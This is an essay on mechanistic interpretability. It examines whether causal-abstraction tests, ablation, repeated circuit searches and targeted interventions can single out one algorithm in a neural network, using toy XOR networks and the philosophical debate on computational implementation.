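When 10% of the units are swapped, even removing units at random looks like a faithful simplification. When 50% are swapped, none of the three candidates comes near Asiaee's minimum standard of 90%. Swapping more units separates the candidates better, but swapping half of them also mixes two images in ways that ordinary inputs may never produce. Causal abstraction has no rule for choosing the swap rate, so a score means little unless the rate is reported with it.

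Asiaee also computed confidence intervals for circuits in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. The test restored a circuit's attention heads in a run on an altered prompt and measured how much of the model's normal preference for the correct name returned. A circuit of three heads recovered 96.4% and one of 13 heads recovered 97.2%. The difference is small, and with 2,000 trials each figure was accurate to about half a percentage point. More trials would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show which circuit is the better explanation. Asiaee likewise distinguishes estimating a score reliably from knowing that the explanation behind it is right.

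Joint swaps also leave P and Q tied in the three-neuron XOR network, where both algorithms passed every one of them.

### Testing the parts left out

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour may be only one of several parts of the network that can produce it. Researchers checked for this in the toy network by treating the whole subcircuit as one component and everything else as its surroundings. They ran the network on a clean input and a corrupted one and copied activations between the runs in four ways.

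| Score | Run | Activations copied in | What should happen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Corrupted | The subcircuit's, from the clean run | The clean answer returns | Several perfect scores |
| Necessity | Clean | The subcircuit's, from the corrupted run | The clean answer disappears | Several perfect scores |
| Completeness | Corrupted | The surroundings', from the clean run | The clean answer does not return | 34 alone scores highest |
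| Independence | Clean | The surroundings', from the corrupted run | The clean answer remains | 34 alone scores highest |

The sufficiency and independence tests both combine a clean subcircuit with corrupted surroundings, but they differ in which side the experimenter holds fixed. If we copy in the subcircuit's activations, later neurons outside it can still respond to them, whereas if we copy in the surroundings, the subcircuit's own later neurons can respond.

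Testing what the explanation omitted gave the clearest separation in the whole series. It settled which neurons to include but not which connections. All versions of number 34, which had the same neurons but different connections, got the same scores, and in some pairs neither version contained the other. The experimenters had listed every subcircuit of a network with four hidden neurons, and several were still tied.

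In language models, requiring completeness can leave even the choice of components open, since the circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* barely overlap and also count as complete. Niels and Iván also give examples in which removing components from an incomplete circuit makes it complete, although one would expect it to need more components.

Ablation is the simplest version of this idea. The researcher removes a part, or replaces its activity with something uninformative, and sees whether the behaviour suffers. This works well for catching explanations that fit only by relying on parts the network doesn't use. For example, two coordinates seemed to control carrying in Llama, but removing them barely affected its addition. Even when removing a part does harm the behaviour, the part may do something other than what the explanation claims, as with the neurons in Yavuz's experiment that supplied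 only a constant. If removing a part has no effect, it may be irrelevant, or another part may have taken over.

Ablation doesn't distinguish P from Q either. In the three-neuron network, the output is 1 when $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$ exceeds 0.5, and both algorithms use all three neurons. If we set $h_3$ to 0, the network computes A OR B. In P, *not both* is then always 1, so the output depends only on *either*. In Q, *only-A* and *only-B* become equal to A and B. Both algorithms therefore compute A OR B, just as the network does.

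### Repeating the search

A researcher might hope to identify the right circuit by repeating the search and seeing which circuit recurs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how often the same circuit does recur. Most automated searches score every connection by its causal effect on each prompt, average the scores over a set of prompts, and keep the highest-scoring connections. They repeated such searches on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, using three standard tasks.

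The scores vary a great deal from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often about half its mean. Searches normally use an approximation because exact effects are slow to compute, and the standard deviation of the approximate effect often exceeded its mean.

To see how this affects the circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new sets of prompts from each original set, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search on each. They measured overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The average rose to 0.790 with freshly generated prompts and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamplings.

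The search settings mattered even more. On a task that asks for a year later than the one in the prompt, one setting gave a circuit of 28 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama, and its answers differed from the model's on 19% of prompts. Another setting gave a circuit of 10 connections whose answers differed on 20%. The overlap between the two circuits was 0.086, or three shared connections.

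These two circuits are nearly equally good explanations with different parts. Many of the other circuits reproduce the model too poorly to be good explanations. For the indirect object task in the same model, every setting produced a circuit that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. When such circuits differ, the search has failed, and we learn little about how many good explanations there are. Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, since some of the instability may come from small samples and rough approximations.

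Finding the same circuit repeatedly wouldn't prove it unique either, because a search that always breaks ties the same way will return the same circuit even if others would do equally well. Repeating the search is mainly useful for discarding a circuit that depends on a lucky set of prompts.

### Testing where the rivals disagree

The tests so far apply the same standard to every candidate. A more direct approach is to find an experiment for which two candidates predict different results, and run it. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turned this into a procedure. They start with a set of candidate causal models, find the lowest-cost intervention for which at least two of them predict different results, perform it on the real system, and discard the candidates whose predictions were wrong. They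 repeat this until no allowed intervention within a chosen cost limit separates the remaining candidates. These may still differ in other ways, but if the true model was in the original set, they all correctly predict the system's response to every allowed intervention within that limit.

Their test resembles the copying system, with colour and numerical size in place of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each image shows three handwritten digits. The first digit selects one of the other two, and the network outputs whether the selected digit is large (5 or more). In the images available to the investigator, large digits are nearly always red and small ones green, so a network that uses colour does as well as one that uses shape. The investigator can recolour a digit or swap a large digit for a small one, or the reverse.

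Khanzadeh and colleagues applied the procedure to 18 networks, with ten images for each. It needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image and used about an eighth of the total resources needed when choosing interventions at random. They then checked the results against every allowed intervention. In all 1,728 runs where the true model was among the candidates, the surviving candidates predicted output probabilities to within 0.05.

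Three of the networks were built so that every candidate explanation of their internal workings was wrong. According to all the candidates, an internal unit that registers the size of the first digit controls which other digit the network reads. In these networks, a separate pathway controlled this instead, and changing the unit had no effect. When the allowed interventions included changing this unit, 97% of runs at the largest testing limit ended with a false guarantee. This happened because the procedure runs only tests for which the candidates predict different results, and they all made the same predictions about this unit. Twenty randomly chosen interventions afterwards revealed 69% of the false guarantees. Researchers who use such a procedure should therefore also run some tests for which all the candidates predict the same result.

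The method also has practical limits. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether a separating intervention exists within a given resource bound is NP-complete in general, but tractable if each intervention may change only a few variables. They also designed their networks with one unit for each digit, so they didn't have to search for an alignment map.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* distinguished between two rival explanations of a real language model, where the researchers did have to search. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months in a circle, and small transformers trained on similar problems compute the answer by moving around a circle. Llama might do the same, or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 into February.

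The two algorithms give the same answer to every question, but they imply different intermediate results in the model. Three months after June and fifteen months after June are both September. If Llama moves around a circle of months, the intermediate result should be the same in both cases. If it adds first, the results should be 9 and 21.

The researchers used DAS to find separate subspaces that hold the answers to month questions and to ordinary sums. They then copied activity in the combined subspace from a month question into an unrelated sum. Month questions with the same answer but different totals made Llama output different numbers, which matched the predicted total in over 60% of cases (including a side effect in which Llama gives the total plus 100). It never answered with a month. Even when Llama had got the month wrong, as it did for twenty months after October, the copied activity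 produced the correct total in 63% of interventions. Activity copied from the sum 6 + 8 into a month question made Llama answer February. For month questions, these transfers succeeded about as often as Llama answers correctly on its own.

DAS can create a connection that the network doesn't use. The agreement here is harder to attribute to DAS's search, because the researchers trained each subspace on only one kind of question and didn't adjust either one to make transfers between tasks succeed. The model had also already begun to combine June and fifteen before the transfer, so the copied activity didn't simply hold them separately for the model to add later. The transfers succeeded after a block of neurons in layer 18, and past that point swapping the starting month alone mostly stopped working, with its IIA falling by about 80 percentage points.

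Ablation supports the same conclusion. In that block, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, write strongly to the subspace for sums. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the block to zero instead reduced it only to 86%.

This is good evidence against the algorithm that moves directly around the circle, but it doesn't show that only one explanation remains. Any other algorithm that computes the full total in the same place would predict the same transfers. The researchers also tested only one model and didn't study how Llama turns 14 into February. The experiment could distinguish the two algorithms because they predicted different results from the same physical operation, and either could have failed the test.

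Explanations that seem to compete can also turn out to describe the same algorithm, which leaves no choice for further tests to settle. Researchers had given different accounts of small networks trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like hours on a clock. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* argues that these networks all learn the same algorithm, whatever their architecture or random starting point.

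P and Q are different algorithms, but no experiment on the hidden layer of the three-neuron network can distinguish them, because they give the same output for every possible hidden state.

### Stating the assumptions

If tests can't narrow the explanations to one, a researcher who reports only one is relying on something besides the tests. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers should say what that is. They borrow the idea from economics, where a paper that claims a causal effect is expected to name the assumptions under which its data support the claim. They want interpretability papers to say in the abstract whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one of them or say what finding would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

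Lin and Liu looked for such statements in ten well-known papers, and none had a section devoted to them. Six papers discussed some assumptions in passing. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating what would make that inference valid.

They also report that none of 30 papers in a larger audit had a dedicated section. That audit is much weaker because its two readers saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, which can't show what sections a paper contains. The readers also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts, because a causal claim needs assumptions whether or not most papers state them.

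Some researchers may object that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need the standards of causal science. Lin and Liu reply that the rule applies only to papers that make causal claims, and that other researchers can describe their results in different terms. They are more concerned that authors would paste in a standard paragraph, and they want reviewers to check that the assumptions have real content.

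Their own list for causal abstraction shows how easy it is to leave out an assumption. It has two: that the match between the network and the causal model holds up under intervention, and that the search found a genuine alignment instead of a statistical accident. In the three-neuron XOR network, both are true of P and Q alike. One paper could state and test both assumptions and report that the network computes XOR with P, and another could do the same for Q. Each paper would also have to assume that no rival explanation fits equally well, which is false for this network.

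## If several algorithms fit, does the network run all of them, one or none?

If no experiment on the hidden layer of the three-neuron XOR network can separate algorithms P and Q, the network may run both, or it may run only one and our tests are too weak to show which. The question may also have no answer beyond which description we find more useful. Philosophers argued about these options long before people tried to interpret language models, because the same question arises for anything that might compute, including brains and even rocks, which are a well-known example in that debate.

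### Does a rock run every program?

In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine that steps through a finite number of states by fixed rules. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's exact physical condition is never the same twice, so we can treat the seven minutes as seven different physical states. If we let A stand for the first, third, fifth and seventh states and B for the rest, the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. John Searle similarly claimed that his wall implements the word processor Wordstar. If these claims are right, and having a mind only requires running the right program, then rocks and walls have minds.

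Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam matched only a single run. An automaton's rules also cover states that didn't occur during those seven minutes, and they hold whatever the surroundings are. If the surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have entered a physical state that corresponds to neither A nor B.

This requirement alone is easy to meet. Suppose one machine outputs 0 for every number it receives, and another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. They behave identically, but only the second seems to test for primes. Now suppose we give the first machine a memory that records all its inputs and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. The memory puts the machine in a different physical state for every history of inputs, so we can match each history to the state the prime tester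 would be in. The dial provides physical states to match any of the prime tester's states that are left over. Chalmers proves that a machine with these two additions implements every finite-state automaton with the same input-output behaviour, including the prime tester.

The lookup table that made Q fit an unsuitable XOR network worked in much the same way. An idle unit kept the four inputs distinct, as the memory did, and hidden states that no input produces filled the remaining entries, as the dial did.

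Chalmers concludes that these automata are too simple, because their states have no parts. He replaces them with combinatorial-state automata, whose states have several components. To implement one, a system needs a separate physical region for each component, and the regions must interact correctly for every combination of their values. A memory in each region is no longer enough, because what one component does next usually depends on the others.

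One could still cheat by making every region record the state of all the regions. With three components, each record would triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps it would be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as long. Chalmers concludes that no realistic system could do this. He thinks such a system wouldn't be a true implementation even if it could exist, but leaves open what further condition would exclude it. The theorem on unrestricted maps avoids this size problem because its coordinates are real numbers, and a single real number can hold a record of any length. It also drops the requirement of separate regions. Chalmers shows that without this requirement, the conditions for a combinatorial automaton reduce to those for a simple one.

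### Running several algorithms at once

Chalmers thinks a system can run more than one computation. A computer can run several programs at once, for example, and one program can run inside another. But he denies that every system runs every computation. On this view, a network runs every algorithm that meets the conditions, and whether an algorithm meets them is an objective matter.

We can build an XOR network for which this is clearly the right answer. Its first hidden layer has three neurons, which store *either*, *both* and a copy of A. Its second hidden layer has two neurons:

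$$\text{only-A} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{either} - \text{both} + A - 1), \qquad \text{only-B} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{either} - \text{both} - A)$$

The output is 1 when *only-A* and *only-B* add up to more than 0.5. The output always follows P's rule when we swap P's variables in the first layer, separately or together, and Q's rule when we swap Q's variables in the second layer. For example, with 00 as the base, copying the value of *either* from 10 gives the first layer the values (1, 0, 0). The second layer then has *only-A* at 0 and *only-B* at 1, so the output is 1, as P requires. The two explanations are compatible because the network computes P's variables, uses them to compute Q's, and then computes the output.

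The three-neuron network is harder because P and Q describe the same neurons at the same moment. The neuron $h_1$ copies A, $h_2$ copies B, $h_3$ is 1 when both inputs are 1, and the output is 1 when $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$ exceeds 0.5. If the neurons count as the physical regions, Chalmers's account surprisingly implies that the network implements P but not Q. We can align *either* with $h_1$ and $h_2$ together, counting it as 1 if at least one of them is 1, and align *both* with $h_3$. The output then follows P's rule for all eight combinations of the neurons' values. Q has no such alignment because *only-A* and *only-B* would each need at least two neurons, and there are only three.

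Concluding that the network really runs P would be rash, because the same rule implies that the AND network from the opening section doesn't store its two inputs. It does store them, each along a direction that involves both neurons, and trained networks often spread variables over many neurons in this way. Chalmers himself worries that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory can keep one item in different places at different times. If we relax the requirement so that directions count as parts, Q fits again.

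### AND or OR?

Chalmers's account may also attribute too many computations to a system, even when it is clear what the system's parts are. The standard example is a logic gate. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes one whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. Nothing inside the gate determines whether high or low voltage means "true". It is an AND gate if high voltage means "true", but an OR gate if low voltage does, because the output is then true whenever at least one input is.

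Some functions, such as NOT, don't have this problem because they stay the same when we exchange true and false. The exchange does change XOR, from "the inputs differ" to "the inputs are equal".

In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir gets a similar result without reversing the labels. His gate distinguishes three voltage levels: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (over 5). We can count only the high level as 1, or both the middle and high levels.

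| Input voltages | Output voltage | Only high counts as 1 | Middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The third column is AND and the fourth is OR. Shagrir also describes a three-level gate that is AND under both groupings. If we alternate the two kinds of gate in a row of four, the row computes AND, AND, AND, AND under one grouping and AND, OR, AND, OR under the other. He argues that one could build very large systems like this, each running two different and equally complex programs. If running the right program is enough for a mind, one such system might have two minds. Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter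 could have more than one mind. Shagrir thinks this possibility makes the theory less plausible, partly because the extra mind would be deluded and would have no effect on anything.

When we relabel the voltages of one of these gates, we change which function it computes. P and Q, by contrast, compute the same function under the same labels and differ only in the steps in between.

The difference matters because we can often settle the labels by looking at what a device is connected to. *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* recounts an example in which a system controls an arm. We would call the system an OR gate if the arm moves when either of two sensors is active, and an AND gate if it moves only when both are. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, also appeal, where necessary, to a device's function in a wider system. But P and Q would move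 the arm in exactly the same cases, so its movements can't help us choose between them.

Something like Shagrir's regrouping can still happen inside a network whose inputs and outputs have fixed labels. In one of the XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues trained, a neuron had three levels of activation, and it was a NAND or a NOR gate depending on where they put the cutoff between 0 and 1. P and Q also group the same hidden states differently.

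Fresco and colleagues don't regard indeterminacy as a defect, and speculate that a brain could use one structure for several tasks by exploiting the different computations the structure makes available. A scientist who finds that a group of neurons fits some function should then look for further evidence, such as how neighbouring structures use the group's output, before using that function to explain behaviour.

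### One algorithm waiting to be found

Many interpretability researchers work as though a network runs one particular algorithm, which better methods would reveal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend this approach in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network that handles new inputs well must have picked up regularities in its training data, and that in doing so it forms internal structures that produce its answers. An explanation can therefore be right or wrong about those structures.

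They call the ideal explanation in terms of these structures the network's ur-explanation, and hold that it is unique. A proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer, so giving the same outputs isn't enough. They allow that some ur-explanations will be uninteresting, because a network may have memorized its answers or rely on a collection of rough rules. They also acknowledge that the project depends on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalize.

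By this standard, the three-neuron network seems to run neither P nor Q. P's variables have the same values on 01 and 10, but the neurons' activations are (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Q's have the same values on 00 and 11, where the activations are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The description that matches every activation is a piece of arithmetic:

$$A + B - 2\,(A \text{ AND } B)$$

This counts the inputs that are 1, then subtracts 2 if both are 1. P and Q are both simplifications of it. Similarly, Shagrir says his gate implements a three-valued function from which both AND and OR follow.

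Requiring an explanation to match the activations perfectly always favours the network's own complete description, which researchers have from the start. But an explanation of a large network has to leave something out. P and Q each leave out a different distinction, and requiring a close match doesn't settle which omission is better.

Someone might reply that there is still a right answer and we just can't find it. Philosophers of science call it underdetermination when the evidence is compatible with more than one theory. Often it is temporary. For example, two accounts of how Llama adds months made the same predictions for every ordinary question, but researchers then found an intervention for which their predictions differed. In other cases it is permanent. In Newton's physics, no experiment could distinguish a universe at absolute rest from one in which everything drifts at the same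 constant speed.

Just as no experiment could tell a drifting universe from one at rest, no result on the hidden layer could separate P from Q. But the universe could conceivably be at rest without our being able to find out. In the XOR network we know every weight and every response to every intervention, so it is hard to see what hidden fact could make Q the true algorithm. The network's history might be such a fact. If an engineer had built the network from a diagram of Q, we might say that it runs Q. A trained network has no such diagram, and we could use its training history to choose between P and Q only if we had a theory of how training produces algorithms.

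### Prediction and control

If no further fact makes P or Q the right answer, we might judge each by how useful it is. On this pragmatic view, a good explanation lets us predict and change what a system does.

Physics has a well-known example. Take a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$. Lagrangian mechanics describes it by its position $x$ and velocity $\dot{x}$, and Hamiltonian mechanics by its position and momentum $p$. Each starts from a different function:

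$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}m\dot{x}^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2, \qquad H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

The rules for deriving the motion from these functions also differ, but both give $m\ddot{x} = -kx$. Physicists use whichever makes a problem easier, and they don't do experiments to find out which one the spring follows.

The spring is an imperfect comparison for P and Q. Momentum is mass times velocity, so we can translate each description of the spring into the other without losing anything. We can't do that with P and Q because neither set of variables determines the other. The spring is closer to the case where we replace *either* with *neither*.

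Still, the pragmatic view doesn't require the two descriptions to be equivalent. Suppose we want to turn the XOR network into one that computes A OR B. We can use P and hold *not both* at 1. If we want "A but not B" instead, Q is more convenient, because we can hold *only-B* at 0. We can't make either change by fixing one variable in the other algorithm, so we have good reason to keep both. Philosophers call this attitude explanatory pluralism.

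Pragmatism's weakness is that control can be too easy to get. The lookup table for Q gave perfect control over the output because we filled in every entry for that purpose. The map through which gender controlled Pythia's verbs also let users change the verb, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how the model normally chooses one. A pragmatist therefore has to say which predictions and kinds of control count.

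### What causal facts leave open

Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of some suitable translation of the network. They are inclined to accept even unrestricted translations as a minimal account of implementation, rather than answer the triviality arguments by allowing only a narrow class, such as linear ones. Their reason is that unrestricted translations still provide perfect control and let an experimenter change one variable without disturbing the others. So when the theorem's assumptions hold, they accept that the network implements every algorithm the theorem covers, but deny that every such claim explains much.

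They consider excluding the strange cases either by admitting only "natural" physical states or by starting from an independent theory of what internal states represent. Either approach would need a justification beyond cause and effect, because the strange translations already correctly predict what would happen under intervention.

In their view, the purpose of the explanation can justify one. Researchers observe only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict what it will do elsewhere, including after further training. The tasks are also open-ended. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, and we explain this by the hierarchical equality algorithm. If the child can also distinguish up arrows from down arrows, we would expect the same success with pairs of arrows. That works only if the child's way of processing arrows gives the right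 value to the variable for "these two match". If our translation has little to do with how the child's mind works, we have no reason to expect that it will.

This argument gives some support to linear maps. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would get variants of a task right, such as one with a price in Turkish lira. But they expect the best restriction on the maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

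They also give a reason not to choose the most accurate explanation automatically. A network might judge equality correctly except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. A causal model with that exception written into its rule fits the network perfectly. But under this model the network correctly computes a slightly odd relation, so it makes no mistake. To say that it misjudges the pair, we have to prefer the simpler model that fits less well.

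This is a persuasive answer to lookup tables, but it doesn't help much with P and Q. Both algorithms start from A and B, so if a network learns to convert some new kind of object into A and B, both predict the same success. Simplicity doesn't clearly separate them either. P needs four operations and Q needs five when they are written with AND, OR and NOT, but each needs three if we add a gate for "this but not that".

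### Organization in the system's own dynamics

Two 2026 papers by the same pair of researchers try to find a system's real organization without relying on an observer's purposes. Their concern is consciousness. If it depends on computation, it can't depend on how an outsider chooses to label a system's states. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, propose two conditions that any relevant property must meet:

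- **C1, system-intrinsic instantiation.** The property must stay the same when we rename the system's variables without changing how they behave.
- **C2, causal-dynamical organization under intervention.** The property must belong to a set of variables that constrain one another, and it must show in how the system responds when we change them.

One account divides the description of a system into three tiers. Labels, such as calling a voltage "1", are arbitrary. Choices about the system's boundary, its variables and the allowed interventions depend on theory, but experiments can show them to be mistaken. Once a researcher has made those choices and has a criterion for selecting the level of detail, the system's responses determine which level is right.

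C1 doesn't distinguish P from Q, because renaming neurons doesn't affect how well either algorithm fits. C2 doesn't distinguish them either, because both algorithms correctly predict the effects of interventions. The hidden neurons never influence one another within a single pass, so if the network doesn't meet the requirement of mutual constraint, it fails to meet it under both descriptions.

Ma and Kanai mention effective information as one criterion for choosing the level of detail. To calculate it in its usual form, we set the variables to every combination of values equally often and measure, in bits, how much we can learn from the next state about which combination we set. We can do this for the three-neuron network if we restrict each variable and neuron to 0 or 1.

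| Description of the hidden layer | From inputs to hidden layer | From hidden layer to output |
|---|---|---|
| P's two variables | 1.5 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Q's two variables | 1.5 bits | 0.81 bits |
| The three neurons | 2 bits | 0.95 bits |

P and Q tie at both steps. In the second step, for instance, P's rule outputs 1 for one of the four combinations and Q's rule outputs 1 for three, so the two rules are equally informative. The three neurons score higher than P or Q, so a researcher who picked the highest score would choose the arithmetic description and reject both algorithms.

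*Canonical Functionalism* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) gives a more exact construction, which treats two internal states as the same if every possible sequence of future inputs would produce the same outputs from both. Merging all such states gives the system's canonical functional structure. In the paper's example, a machine with four internal states reports whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s. The four states form two pairs, and the states within each pair always behave alike, so the canonical structure has two states.

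They prove that any two systems with the same complete input-output behaviour have the same canonical structure. So if we can only set the inputs and read the outputs, the construction can't distinguish between the opening section's two hand-made XOR networks, although interchange interventions can. A large enough lookup table can also share the canonical structure of the system it copies, whereas Ma and Kanai intend C2 to exclude lookup tables.

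Kanai and Ma allow interventions to count among the possible interactions, and the result depends on which interventions we include. For the three-neuron network, the hidden states produced by the four inputs merge as follows.

| What we may change | Hidden states that count as the same |
|---|---|
| Inputs only | 00 with 11, and 01 with 10 |
| Inputs and single neurons | None |
| Inputs and P's variables | 01 with 10 |
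| Inputs and Q's variables | 00 with 11 |

If we allow interventions on P's variables, we get exactly the distinctions that P makes, and the same holds for Q. The construction is objective once we have chosen the interventions, but here the answer depends on that choice. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that they have no intrinsic rule for choosing. They reply that a bad choice can be empirically wrong, because it predicts effects that don't occur. In this network, every effect that P or Q predicts does occur, so this test rules out neither.

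## Does a shared model show shared organization when each system also fits unshared rivals?

Having several explanations for one network causes a new problem when we compare that network with something else. Suppose system 1 fits the causal models P and Q but not R, while system 2 fits P and R but not Q. (The letters now stand for any three causal models, not only the XOR algorithms.) A researcher who has tried only P will find that it fits both systems, and may reason as follows:

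1. Both systems fit P.
2. A system that fits a model has the organization that the model describes.
3. Therefore both systems have organization P.

The second step also applies to Q and R. If fitting a model is enough to show that a system has that model's organization, then system 1 also has organization Q and system 2 also has organization R, so the tests show two unshared organizations as well as the shared one. If fitting isn't enough, then the fact that both systems fit the shared model doesn't show that they share an organization. How far the inference holds depends on how the three models are related and on whether a system can run more than one of them.

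### Three cases

One example is a task with four inputs, A to D, where the right answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Model P has one intermediate variable, which records whether A and B differ, and computes the answer from that variable, C and D. Q adds a variable for whether C and D differ, while R adds one for whether the first three inputs contain an odd number of 1s. Dropping the added variable from Q or R leaves P. So if one system runs Q and another runs R, both compare A with B and then continue differently. In this case, sharing P does show shared organization, because Q and R differ only in details that P leaves out.

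How much two systems share depends on how much P contains. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) points out that every physical system implements the automaton with a single internal state, so sharing that model tells us nothing about two systems. He contrasts it with a model of 1,000 components that can each take ten values, which has $10^{1000}$ overall states and a rule for what follows each one. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states obeys all the rules at less than one in $(10^{1000})^{10^{1000}}$. But that figure is for one fixed translation, and a researcher who searches for a translation can try many. The causal models that people fit to networks also tend to have only two or three variables.

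Now suppose the three models are rivals. With three inputs, P can compare A with B and then compare the result with C. Q compares B with C first and then brings in A, and R compares A with C first and then brings in B. All three output 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, but knowing whether A and B differ doesn't tell us whether B and C differ. We can build one system that fits P and Q, and another that fits P and R.

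| | First stage stores | Second stage stores | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | whether A and B differ; B; C | A; whether B and C differ | 64 | 64 | 32 |
| System 2 | whether A and B differ; A; C | B; whether A and C differ | 64 | 32 | 64 |

Each system computes its second stage from its first, and outputs 1 if the two values in the second stage differ. The last three columns give the number of base-source pairs, out of 64, that each model gets right with the best placement we can find for its variable within a single stage. Chance is 32.

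Nothing in this construction makes any of the perfect fits spurious. System 1 compares A with B and later B with C. If each system implements every model that fits it, the two systems share one of their several organizations. This is consistent with Chalmers's view that a system can run more than one computation. Two computers that run the same clock program share that program, but we wouldn't conclude that they are organized alike overall.

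In the third case, each system runs only one of the models that fit it, and the other fit is an artefact of the test, like the map that made gender control Pythia's verbs. System 1 then runs P or Q, and system 2 runs P or R. That gives four combinations, and both systems run P in only one of them. If the two candidates for each system are equally likely, and what one system runs tells us nothing about the other, the chance that both run P is

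$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The equal weights and the independence are both assumptions. If we have other reasons to be 90% confident in P for each system, and keep the independence, the chance that both run P rises to 81%. If both systems came from the same training procedure, their organizations may be correlated, and even with equal weights the chance could be anything from 0 to 1/2. The weights also depend on how we list the candidates. If we count a relabelled copy of Q as a separate model for system 1, P's share for that system falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the chance that both run P falls from 1/4 to 1/6, although the system has not changed.

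Sharing more models doesn't show that two systems share an organization. With unrestricted translations, two suitable XOR networks share all 56 formulas that Méloux and colleagues listed. Yet if each network runs just one of them, and we treat all 56 as equally likely, the chance that both run the same one is 1 in 56.

### How much evidence is a shared fit?

A shared fit can be evidence for a shared organization without proving it. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

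$$\frac{\Pr(\text{both fit P} \mid \text{their organizations match})}{\Pr(\text{both fit P} \mid \text{their organizations differ})}$$

To update, we multiply our starting odds by this ratio. Suppose that before any test we think two systems have a one in ten chance of having the same organization, which is odds of 1 to 9. We can't start from the one in four above because that figure already reflects the fits. All the numbers here are illustrative.

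| Test | Shared fit if they match | Shared fit if they differ | Ratio | Chance of a match afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that discriminates | 90% | 5% | 18 | 67% |
| One that almost anything passes | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 11% |

The first test raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:1. The second barely changes them, even though matching systems pass it more often. So a report that both systems passed a test is hard to interpret until someone has run the same test on systems that lack the organization.

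Some tests do badly by this standard. An algorithm can fit a network that has never learned the task if the translation between them is flexible enough. Comparisons between networks and brains have a milder version of this problem. Researchers usually predict the response of each recorded neuron or small volume of tissue from a weighted sum of the activity of a network's units. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, note that untrained networks with a good architecture often predict brain responses substantially above chance, though typically less well than trained ones. Most of the evidence therefore comes from how much better a trained network predicts these responses than an untrained copy does.

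Model stitching is another test that is too easy to pass. The researcher trains a map that converts one network's activity into a form a second network can use, replaces the second network's activity with the result, and checks whether that network still behaves correctly. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) cites work that stitched together networks trained on notably different tasks. Grant's experiments on networks that had learned to count suggest why this is possible. Stitching between them worked almost perfectly even when the map passed on only two dimensions, while methods that replace only the relevant part of the activity needed about four. Because stitching overwrites all of the activity, a map can succeed by producing just one working state for each behaviour, even if it doesn't capture how the second network's states normally vary.

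Grant proposes a stricter test, which learns a rotation for each network and swaps only the part that matters for behaviour. The swaps have to work in both directions and within each network, and Grant reports the score for the worst direction. One experiment that comes close to our question used small recurrent networks that saw a run of up to 20 items and then responded. Some gave one response per item, others gave the remainder after dividing the number of items by four, and others rounded the number to the nearest multiple of three. Networks from all three tasks fitted a causal model with a single variable for number. But when Grant copied that variable from a network trained on one task into a network trained on another, the results fell short of what we would expect if both represented numbers in the same way.

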